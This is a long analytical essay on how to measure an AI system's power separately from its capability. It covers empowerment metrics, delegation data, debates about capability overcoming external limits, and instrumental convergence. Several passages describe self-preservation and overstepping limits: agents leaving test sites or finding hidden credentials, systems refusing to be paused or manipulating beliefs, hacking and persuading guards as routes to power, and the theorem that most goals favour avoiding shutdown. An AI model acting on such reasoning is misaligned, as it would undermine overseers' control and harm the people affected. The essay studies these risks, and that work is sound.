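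Agents rarely take just one action. For an agent that chooses from a fixed set of actions at each of T steps, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) gives an upper limit on empowerment of T times the logarithm of the number of actions. If the purchasing model places ten orders and chooses among eight suppliers each time, its limit is 10 × log₂ 8 = 30 bits. The model reaches this limit only if every sequence of orders leads to a distinguishable result. Nobody could check every sequence in a real hospital, so researchers have to estimate empowerment from samples of behaviour.

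### Estimates for language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed a method for estimating the influence of agents that read and write text. They trained neural networks on records of an agent's actions and observations, then compared how well the networks could pick out a later observation with and without knowing the action. The more knowing the action helps, the more influence the agent has. In two simple games, moving around a grid and the Tower of Hanoi, they could calculate the true values, and the estimates put situations in much the same order as the true values did (rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94).

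Song and colleagues' "effective empowerment" measures the influence an agent has when it acts in its usual way, rather than the maximum in the original definition, so it depends on skill. When they removed the instruction to reason step by step, effective empowerment in the grid fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01, although the grid had not changed. They propose the measure as a stand-in for capability. In three of the four kinds of website they tested, the more empowered agents also earned higher rewards.

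The exceptions are more informative about power. One model did badly at tasks on a copy of Reddit but had a high score, because in 40% of its attempts it left the test site for external websites, including the real Reddit. The high score is an error if it is meant to predict success, but it is a useful warning about what the system can reach. However, in a set of customer-service tasks where every model nearly always failed, small models scored higher than large ones only because their invalid commands produced a variety of error messages, which gave them no useful control over anything.

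In another experiment, Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site and left the username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o with a one-step memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts, but without memory it never did. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. Negative values come from the approximation. A hospital could use a score like this to notice when a system gains access to something important, without first listing everything it should not touch.

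The games also suggest a way to separate capability from power. The researchers calculated the maximum possible empowerment, which depends on the rules of the game, and compared it with what the agents achieved. The share of the maximum that an agent achieves shows how well it uses the options the game gives it. As the researchers added boxes to the grid or disks to the puzzle, this share fell, and so did the agents' rewards. But the puzzle has only 81 positions with four disks, and no one has calculated a maximum for anything like a hospital group.

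### Measuring the power people keep

One can also measure an AI system's power by how much power it leaves to the people around it. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, consider many goals a person might have and estimate how likely she is to achieve each one, given her limited rationality and the AI's behavior. She has more power if she can achieve more of these goals. They then combine the results for everyone, giving extra weight to people with little power.

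Suppose a nurse might want any of four kinds of glove. If the purchasing model stocks all four and she can get whichever she wants, she has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power over gloves, compared with 1 bit if it stocks two. A right of appeal that she has never heard of might increase her empowerment, because she could in principle use it, but it does little to improve her chance of getting the gloves. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* treats a robot's behaviour as part of a person's environment, so her empowerment also depends on the AI.

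Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to use the metric as a goal. They analysed a series of simple situations and trained a robot in a small grid world, and concluded that increasing human power might be a safer goal than an ordinary reward. But they also found that a system with this goal may manipulate people's beliefs, take power from some people to give more to others, or refuse to let anyone pause it, whenever doing so raises people's total power.

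For this reason, the system should not push the metric as high as it can. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), the robot chooses each action with a probability proportional to

$$2^{\beta Q}$$

where Q is how much the action should do for human power in the long run, in bits, and β is how strongly the robot prefers high scores. With β = 1, an action that scores one bit higher is twice as likely. With β = 3, it is eight times as likely. A lower β limits the damage if the metric is wrong, and the paper expects it to "almost certainly miss" some important aspects of power. The same paper suggests using the metric as a constraint, so that a robot with some other goal must not reduce people's power. An auditor could use it more modestly, to compare what nurses and suppliers can achieve before and after a model arrives.

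### Records of what people delegate

Nobody has yet measured empowerment across real workplaces, but AI companies have begun publishing data on how much they and their customers delegate to AI. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and from nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a program or sending a message.

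Half of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth even when Anthropic released new models, whereas capability alone should have produced jumps. This is some of the best evidence that delegation changes partly for reasons other than capability, such as growing trust or more ambitious projects. Anthropic also mentions METR's five-hour horizon for Opus 4.5, but the difference between five hours and 45 minutes doesn't measure unused capability, because METR's figure is the time a person would need and Anthropic's is the time the model ran.

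Users with little experience let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for less experienced users. Many experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching the work, so an auditor who looked only at permissions would wrongly conclude that they had given up control. Overseeing AI this way may be easier for programmers than for hospital buyers, because software is easy to test before anyone uses it.

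Among the customers' tool calls, 80% appeared to have some safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls in the sample, appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls and sometimes mistakenly labeled them as having human involvement. Anthropic also could not tell whether a trade that an agent ordered ever took place, or whether someone reviewed the result later.

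Claude also rated the calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Routine checks on computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. As with Feng and colleagues' calculator agent, an AI could act alone without having much effect. About 12% of the times Claude Code stopped by itself, it lacked the power to finish its task and was asking for the missing credentials or access.

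Later studies cover more people but provide less evidence about control. Anthropic examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people and reported that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which suggests considerable reliance. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes research on roughly 250,000 conversations, more than half of which involved delegating consequential tasks. Neither figure shows how easily those people could manage without Claude.

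AI companies also delegate their own research to AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate, which relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, measures how much of the work Claude led, but not whether the people supervising it could spot a bad decision or how long staff would need to take the work back. The models also improved between February and August, so the increase reflects capability as well as delegation.

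Outsiders can check only part of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's overall conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises the main finding as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This estimate describes how much AI contributes to research, and AI can speed up research without having any say in its direction.

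Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code at the time, so it was clearly writing code without deciding alone what happened to it. But a person who contributed to a change may have redesigned it or only corrected a name, and the other 12% could be trivial fixes or changes to the systems that monitor the AI. This 12% and Anthropic's 26% don't show that Claude has twice as much power, because Google DeepMind counted code changes and Anthropic rated research work.

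### What a power assessment would record

Some frameworks already assess a system's surroundings separately from its skill. Morris and colleagues (2024) grade AI systems by performance and generality, and treat autonomy as a separate deployment choice. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles include efficacy, which depends on an agent's tools and environment. Neither framework measures how hard a system is to replace, although that was the main difference between deployment C and the neighbouring group that kept its buyers.

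The resource-based, relational and structural theories each suggest something to record. For deployment C, a simple assessment might look like this:

| What to record | How to find out | Deployment C |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Check accounts, contracts and spending limits | Every ordering account and 400 million euros a year |
| People affected, and in what part of their lives | List users, suppliers and patients | Staff and patients of 40 hospitals, through their supplies; small suppliers, through most of their income |
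| Size of the effect on them | Compare what they do with and without the system, as in Dahl's M | Suppliers' prices and sales before and after the model arrived |
| Time to replace the system | Switch it off for a trial period | About four months, with supplies for 14 days |
| Cost of replacing it | Price new staff, shortages and emergency orders | At least 13 million euros |

The last figure assumes that emergency suppliers would charge 10% more for four months, a period in which the hospitals spend about 133 million euros. It leaves out salaries and any harm to patients. The trial period matters because managers can easily believe they could take over the work when nobody has tried it for two years. The neighbouring group effectively runs such a trial every month.

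These entries can be filled in without a purchasing test, and a capability test would not provide any of them. Anthropic similarly argues that testing before release can't fully describe how much autonomy an agent has in practice, because that also depends on users and product design.

### Where the measurements mix

Power can depend on capability even when the two are recorded separately. In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, a 2026 paper on agents and agenthood, a simulated agent's empowerment rises steadily with its skill, because skill makes the results of its actions less noisy. The robot in the storeroom would gain power in the same way if it learned to open a sticking door.

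Power cannot always be divided into a part that comes from the model and a part that comes from its surroundings, as Song and colleagues' login experiment shows. Suppose a website offers two outcomes to anyone and eight to people who log in. A password is hidden on the site, and only a strong model can find it.

| | No password on the site | Password on a hidden page |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 1 bit | 1 bit |
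| Strong model | 1 bit | 3 bits |

The hidden password adds 2 bits for the strong model and nothing for the weak one. Without a password to find, greater skill adds nothing. So we can't say how much of the 3 bits comes from skill, just as we can't say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. An auditor can still measure all four combinations of model and deployment by testing several models in one deployment and one model in several deployments. If the auditor only read the permissions, both models would score 1 bit.

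Influence through other people is harder to measure. Song and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment leaves out indirect influence on what others believe and decide, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the usual formula does not extend directly to several interacting agents. An experiment can measure one step at a time, but effects shrink with each step. Suppose a draft adds 0.6 to the chance that a clerk orders a dressing, and her order adds 0.1 to the chance that the manufacturer keeps making it. If the draft affects the manufacturer only through her order, it adds 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 to that second chance. Detecting an effect a tenth as large takes roughly a hundred times as many observations, and one hospital may never have enough.

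Dahl's doubt that power fits on a single scale applies to these measures too. Bits measure how many outcomes can be distinguished, regardless of their importance, so a choice among four glove colours scores 2 bits and a choice between ordering insulin and letting it run out scores 1. Time horizons have a natural unit, but a model with a 40-hour horizon is not four times as capable as one with a 10-hour horizon in any useful sense. Combining euros, people and months of replacement time into one score would require weights, and there is no theory for choosing them.

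Sometimes an auditor can rank systems by power without deciding how much each measure of power should count. The model has more power in deployment C than in deployment B because it has more money, affects at least as many people and is harder to replace. A system that advises ten million voters but can't spend any money is harder to compare with the model in C. Which of them has more power depends on how much votes matter compared with medical supplies, and no measurement can settle that.

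## Whether greater capability brings greater power

An auditor can record the purchasing model's test score and its power separately because the hospitals decide what the model may spend and who checks it. Some writers on AI risk expect this kind of control to fail. They argue that a sufficiently capable system could get money, access and help for itself, so its power would depend much less on what people had chosen to give it.

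### The argument that capability overcomes its limits

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He listed six strategic abilities and described how a system that far exceeded people at any of them could use that ability to gain power. The last column of this table adds what the system would still need.

| Ability | What it could bring | What the system would still need |
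|---|---|---|
| Improving its own intelligence | A better version of itself | Computing power for training and tests |
| Strategy | Plans that succeed against opponents | The means to carry them out |
| Persuasion | Support from people, including its guards | Listeners with something to hand over |
| Hacking | Stolen money and computing power, control of machines | A connection and a flaw to exploit |
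| Technological research | New weapons and methods of surveillance | Laboratories, materials and factories |
| Economic work | Income | Customers and an account to receive payment |

One ability can supply what another needs. For example, a system can spend its income on computing power, which lets it run more copies of itself and earn more income. Bostrom thought that a system good enough at improving its own intelligence could acquire the other five abilities.

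The argument can be set out like this:

1. People gain power largely through skills such as planning, persuasion, invention and earning money.
2. AI systems can become much better than people at all of these.
3. The limits on an AI system depend on people and software, and a skilled enough system can persuade the people, break into the software or find a way around both.
4. A system can run as thousands of copies that pursue the same goal, so it needs less help from people than a human would.
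5. A sufficiently capable system could therefore gain great power, whatever permissions it started with.

The conclusion is about what a system could do, not whether it would try to. In deployment A, for example, a much more capable model might talk the clerk into approving anything, or find a flaw in the ordering software.

### Limits outside the system

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) that people who worry about superintelligence should ask about power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can change their environment far more, because they have better tools, knowledge and institutions. AI is another tool, so it can also increase what people can do.

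In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their September 2025 restatement, Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For this reason, they don't expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, to lead to superintelligence. They also thought researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. That judgment looks less secure now that Claude leads a growing share of Anthropic's research, but their argument about outside limits doesn't depend on it.

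In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mostly give evidence of how slowly careful institutions adopt AI. They had reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals would do, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, and most used simple, decades-old statistical methods. A tool from the health software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The game-playing program AlphaZero needed only hours to learn, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because a car's mistakes can kill people and developers had to expand their road tests gradually.

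The AI Futures Project replied that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. On this view, self-driving cars took so long partly because the software needed far more experience than a person does, and a better learner would need fewer rounds of testing. This is a good reply because it shows that some limits that look external shrink as capability grows. It applies less well to a medical trial that has to follow patients for five years, since a cleverer system could design a better trial but would still have to wait for the results.

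The AI Futures Project also thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the wrong adopters. It expects the most aggressive users to set the pace, and the most important of these to be AI companies, governments and armed forces. When the Project wrote its reply, there was still no good AI tool for detecting sepsis, but it cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any hospital deciding to adopt it. That figure shows how quickly a system can gain a chance to influence people, but not how often the doctors changed a treatment because of what they read.

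The two sides also disagree about whether defences would hold against a hostile system. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the problem to phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent messages to get people's passwords. They think email filters, browser protections and staff training work better than trying to build a model that nobody can misuse. In reply, the AI Futures Project borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who wrote that a good password will protect you from ordinary criminals but not from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency. It adds that no computer security frees spy agencies from worrying about whether their own employees are loyal.

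A disloyal employee is a better comparison for an AI system than Mossad is. An employee starts with access to the building and the files, and a model that a company has put to work also starts with access. Mossad is a poor example of capability overcoming outside limits because it already has a state's money and agents. It shows that ordinary defences fail against an adversary with both great skill and great power, but not how skill alone would produce that power.

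### Authority, trust and many copies

Patel traces power mainly to authority and trust, and doubts that this kind of skill is what makes people powerful. Patel thinks strategy games such as Go and Diplomacy, where the better strategist tends to win, have misled people about how power works. Physicists are extremely good at abstract reasoning, but they don't run the world. AI companies are mostly training their models to do jobs such as coding, which has at best a weak connection with power among people.

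However, this evidence comes from comparing people with one another, and the gap in ability between a person and a far more capable machine might be much larger than the gaps between people. Height may be a poor predictor of who scores most among professional basketball players, who are nearly all tall, but it doesn't follow that a team of short people would do well against them.

A commenter on Patel's essay argued that people with different talents have to cooperate to achieve anything large, and that power usually goes to whoever is best placed to direct them. An AI system could run as thousands of nearly identical copies, each with a physicist's understanding of technology and a politician's understanding of people. Such a group would be more like a society than like one clever person, and capable societies have often become powerful at the expense of others.

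Patel partly agrees. Trevithick died poor, but Britain had many people like him, and they helped it build an empire. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, which would still leave AI systems with a lot of power. The disagreement is mainly about whether AI systems would gain that power by outwitting people or by doing business with them.

Copying an AI system makes it easier for the system to cooperate with itself, but doesn't make outsiders recognise its authority. A thousand copies of the purchasing model could agree on a plan to buy a glove maker, but the bank would still reject the payment unless it came from an authorised account. The copies would have to steal access to an account, persuade somebody to give them access, or be useful enough that the hospitals chose to do so.

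### A prediction about forecasting

Most of this dispute concerns systems that don't exist yet, but Narayanan and Kapoor made a prediction that researchers can already test. They wrote that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. The petition experiments described earlier don't test this second prediction, because signing a petition doesn't necessarily go against the signer's interests.

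Narayanan and Kapoor reasoned that much of the error in forecasting comes from chance, and that trained people are already close to the limit of what is possible. They contrasted this with chess, where massive computation gives a machine a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project accepts that forecasting has a limit but sees no reason to put it at the human level. It argues that someone making the same argument in 1980 would have put the limit at the level of professional pundits, whom the best forecasters have since beaten. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never thought human ability was fixed, and that better data and tools can help both people and AI.

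The most direct test comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. It combines the forecasts within each team, and hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

$$S = 100 \ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}}\right)$$

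where each p is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave it 50% and the professionals gave it 60%, the bots score about −18. A score of 0 means that the teams did equally well.

Metaculus published the spring 2026 results in September, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported the summer results in December. The third column below shows what each average would mean on a single question where the bots gave the correct outcome a 50% probability.

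| Season | Bot team's average score | Professionals' equivalent probability | Statistically clear lead for the professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 56.0% | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 54.7% | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 59.7% | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 61.1% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 50.6% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 50.1% | No |

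In spring, the teams answered 99 of the same questions. The 95% confidence interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been slightly better, but the professionals no longer had the large lead they held in 2025. The professionals still did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. In summer, the professionals' lead of 0.26 points was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot that season, down from nine in spring.

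The bots caught up with a trained human team but did not outperform it, which is consistent with the prediction but doesn't confirm it. If the bots stay level with the professionals for several more years, that will support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that both are close to the limit. A clear and lasting lead for the bots would refute the prediction. The questions also covered much more than geopolitics, including sport, cryptocurrencies and how many cars Tesla would deliver, so a test of the exact prediction would need enough geopolitical questions to analyse separately.

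Other contests look slightly better for AI. People and bots compete individually in the Metaculus Cup. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. A bot was leading the summer contest on 20 August, de Neufville wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville, who has worked with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. AI systems finished first and second in September, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). A season has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot.

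The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July 2026. Superforecasters are people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute had compared AI models, which keep improving, with forecasts people made in 2024. The institute acknowledged that this comparison gets less reliable over time and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. The Metaculus comparison avoids the problem because both teams forecast in the same season.

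Some kinds of forecasting remain largely untested. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI at least as good as the best people at ordinary questions, such as whether a party will win an election, but lists conditional forecasts as an open problem. An example of a conditional forecast is how that party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Bostrom's strategic planner needs conditional forecasts most, because it has to predict what would happen if it acted.

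The Metaculus data also give limited evidence about the argument from many copies. In summer, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08 because the weaker forecasters made the average worse. Copies of one strong model wouldn't have that problem, but they would tend to make the same mistakes, so averaging their forecasts would help less than averaging those of different models of equal skill. Thousands of copies could still divide up a large job, but these contests don't measure that.

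Even if the bots clearly won, that would show only that AI had surpassed people at one skill, forecasting. A purchasing model might correctly predict that a glove maker will go bankrupt in March, but in deployment A the hospitals would avoid that supplier only if the clerk acted on the warning. Narayanan and Kapoor could be wrong about forecasting and still be right that limits outside a system restrict its power.

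### Three routes to power

A system could turn capability into power by taking power, by being given it or by becoming indispensable. The argument for lasting outside limits is stronger against some of these routes than against others.

Taking power depends most directly on capability. Hacking is the clearest example, since a system that can find a new flaw in a bank's software may reach accounts that nobody meant it to reach. In *The Silent Consensus*, an October 2026 lecture, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, explains that AI systems had found serious vulnerabilities in core parts of the internet, and that their discoverers were disclosing them so that others could fix them. The same month, a hacker used AI agents to breach more than a hundred company websites, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*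 (2026).

In both cases the skill was finding flaws, which the defenders fixed and the hacker exploited. How much power this skill gives an attacker depends on whether defenders have equally good models and how fast they can repair their software. A better model might leave the attacker no more powerful than before if everyone had it, but it would be much more dangerous if only the attacker did. A system that could also earn money and persuade people would have other ways to gain access after the flaws were fixed.

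An AI system can gain power when people see it perform well and decide to give it a larger budget or fewer checks. Its capability is a reason for their decision, though a good reputation could persuade them just as well. The system doesn't have to break through outside limits, because the people responsible for those limits remove them.

### The argument over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about how much authority people should hand to AI systems. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Their reasoning resembles the argument that once self-driving cars are statistically safer than human drivers, insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths.

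Mills also collected remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. Amodei also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Executives at rival companies had already publicly supported human control, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted people to have agency over the future and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month.

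Amodei replied on the day the Axios article appeared. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to democratic processes and that even a more efficient form of rule would not justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He would slow or stop even some task-specific uses, such as AI helping to develop its successors without enough human supervision. Axios stood by its report.

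Amodei also accused rivals of using phrases such as "human control and agency" as slogans while building much the same products. Constantin reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI* (2026) that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed. Altman and Amodei have similar stated positions. Both reject AI government, and both sell systems that do more and more work without supervision.

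In practice, governing is hard to separate from completing a task. The model in deployment C handles the whole task of buying gloves for 40 hospitals, and in doing so it also decides which small suppliers stay in business, a choice that people might expect an accountable official to make. A system can acquire this kind of power without anyone proposing that AI should govern, because people can hand over tasks that each seem reasonable to delegate.

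Some people in the industry regard a handover as unavoidable rather than desirable. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule permanently. He would have preferred a different outcome but saw no alternative once superintelligence existed. Ball calls this view the "silent consensus", and told the audience at Harvard that people share it because a handover seems inevitable, not because they think it is good. The evidence that the view is common comes mainly from unnamed employees and Ball's own impression. If it is common, it could help bring about the handover, because people who expect to lose a decision have less reason to defend their right to make it.

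The AI Futures Project's point about aggressive adopters is strongest here, because a hospital group that sensibly keeps its clerk may face a rival that buys more cheaply without one. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that governments can impose the same limits on both groups, so that neither gains by removing them. Their guide describes both limits that already exist outside AI systems and limits that should exist, so their argument is partly a recommendation.

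### Becoming indispensable

The model in deployment C became indispensable when the buyers left. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe would happen the same way across a whole society. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears a similar world, in which people no longer understand finance, politics or science because the systems that run them have become too complicated. People who don't understand a system can't easily take back its work, even if they keep the legal right to do so.

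Capability helps a system reach this position, since hospitals are unlikely to lay off all their buyers for a model that fails half its tasks. Once the system is there, capability matters much less. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious. They use this to show how slowly institutions adopt new technology, but the old equipment has also kept its position for decades while far more capable technology was available. If a developer offered the hospitals in deployment C a better purchasing model, they might have to keep the old one for months while they checked whether the new one could order insulin reliably.

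## What arguments about power-seeking AI mean by power

The purchasing model in deployment C became hard to switch off because the hospitals' buyers left, which the model did nothing to cause. By contrast, the best-known argument that AI could be catastrophic concerns systems that would try to gain power and keep it, because power helps with almost any goal. Over the course of that argument, the meaning of "power" shifts from an agent's ability to get what it wants to control over humanity.

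### From survival and resources to control over humanity

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things. Bostrom developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis in 2012. A system can't make paperclips or prove theorems once it is switched off, so either goal gives it a reason to prevent that. Money and computing power would also help with both goals. Bostrom's list of such means includes better thinking, new technology and keeping one's present goals, since a system that no longer aims to make paperclips will probably make fewer of them.

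Because these things are useful, Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents would pursue them. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* treats the claim that agents would pursue them as a separate one that needs its own argument. For example, a billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many goals, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because the attempt would take too much time and might well fail.

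*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) builds its argument from six premises about the years up to 2070, each of which assumes the earlier ones are true. The last column of this table adds the sense of power that each premise needs.

| | Premise | Sense of power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developers can affordably build systems that outdo the best people at skills such as strategy, science or persuasion, that make plans, and that understand what power would let them do | Capability, at skills that bring people power |
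| 2 | Developers have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | Granted power, since users give the systems tasks and accounts |
| 3 | Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | Power to, because more options help with most goals |
| 4 | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | Effective power beyond what people granted |
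| 5 | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Power over people |
| 6 | That loss is an existential catastrophe | The power people keep, and how much it matters |

Carlsmith put the chance that all six hold at about 5% in April 2021, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

Instrumental convergence mainly supports the third premise. Carlsmith calls power useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition", and suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading name for power-seeking. A system can pursue the wrong goal without seeking power. Suppose the software that runs an electricity grid supplies only town A during storms, although its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. This could do a lot of harm, but the software would be seeking power only if it did something like break into other computers to improve its planning, or stop engineers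 from taking back control of the grid.

Even simple systems have learned to control resources. OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space, and rewarded them only for staying hidden or finding the other team. Both teams learned to take control of blocks and ramps. The hiders locked up ramps they didn't need, because the seekers could use them to get over walls. In this game, one side gained options by taking them from the other.

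Carlsmith answers the objection that people rarely pursue great power by arguing that, for most of them, the returns are too low for the effort. Few people try to build a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, and a very capable system might be able to gain a lot of power with little effort. Gallow objects that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that the drawbacks will be small is assuming something about the system's desires. This is a good point about drawbacks such as lost time or harm to others. But the chance of failure also matters, and a system that is better at hacking will fail less often regardless of its desires.

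### What the POWER theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the thesis a mathematical form. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each, so a goal is just a list of rewards, one per state. The POWER of a state is the best result the agent could achieve from there, averaged over many possible goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

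V* is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would earn, starting from state s. The formula leaves out R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for agents that give more weight to later rewards. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose a delivery robot has to park for good in one of several bays. The reward for each bay is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the robot can reach n bays, it picks the one with the highest reward. All n rewards are below x with probability xⁿ, so the best one is on average

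$$\int_0^1 (1 - x^n)\,dx = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

Shutdown leads to only one end state, so its POWER is 1/2. A corridor that leads to three bays has a POWER of 3/4.

Suppose the robot now chooses between shutdown and the corridor, which leads to the other three end states. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so avoiding shutdown is better under three goals in four. This assumes a patient robot, since an impatient one might give more weight to the reward for standing in the corridor than to the reward for where it ends up.

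| Bays the corridor leads to | POWER of the corridor | Goals that favour avoiding shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 2 in 3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3 in 4 |
| 99 | 99/100 | 99 in 100 |

The theorem doesn't depend on these particular random rewards. If a goal makes shutdown the best end state, swapping the rewards of shutdown and one of the bays gives a new goal that makes that bay the best. This works for each of the three bays, so more goals favour a bay than favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues write that "most" goals favour keeping options open, meaning most ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. In the game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost can reach only the "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other situations. Most goals therefore favour staying alive, including goals unrelated to the score.

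POWER measures "power to". The robot's surroundings respond to it in fixed ways, and the model contains no other people who could resist, give way or lose anything. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet formally understand "if, when, or why" seeking POWER tends to disempower other agents.

Someone can have complete "power to" without disempowering anyone else. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that they would go along with any other suggestion. Each of them could get any pizza with certainty, so each has absolute power over the order, and nobody has taken power from anyone else. By Dahl's measure they even have power over one another, because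 any of them could change what the rest agree to eat. Their power would conflict only if they wanted different pizzas and stopped deferring to each other.

### Whether agents would seek that much power

An agent may seek some power without seeking enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly point out that a state that seeks power may still not destroy rival states, because it cares at least a little about the people who live in them.

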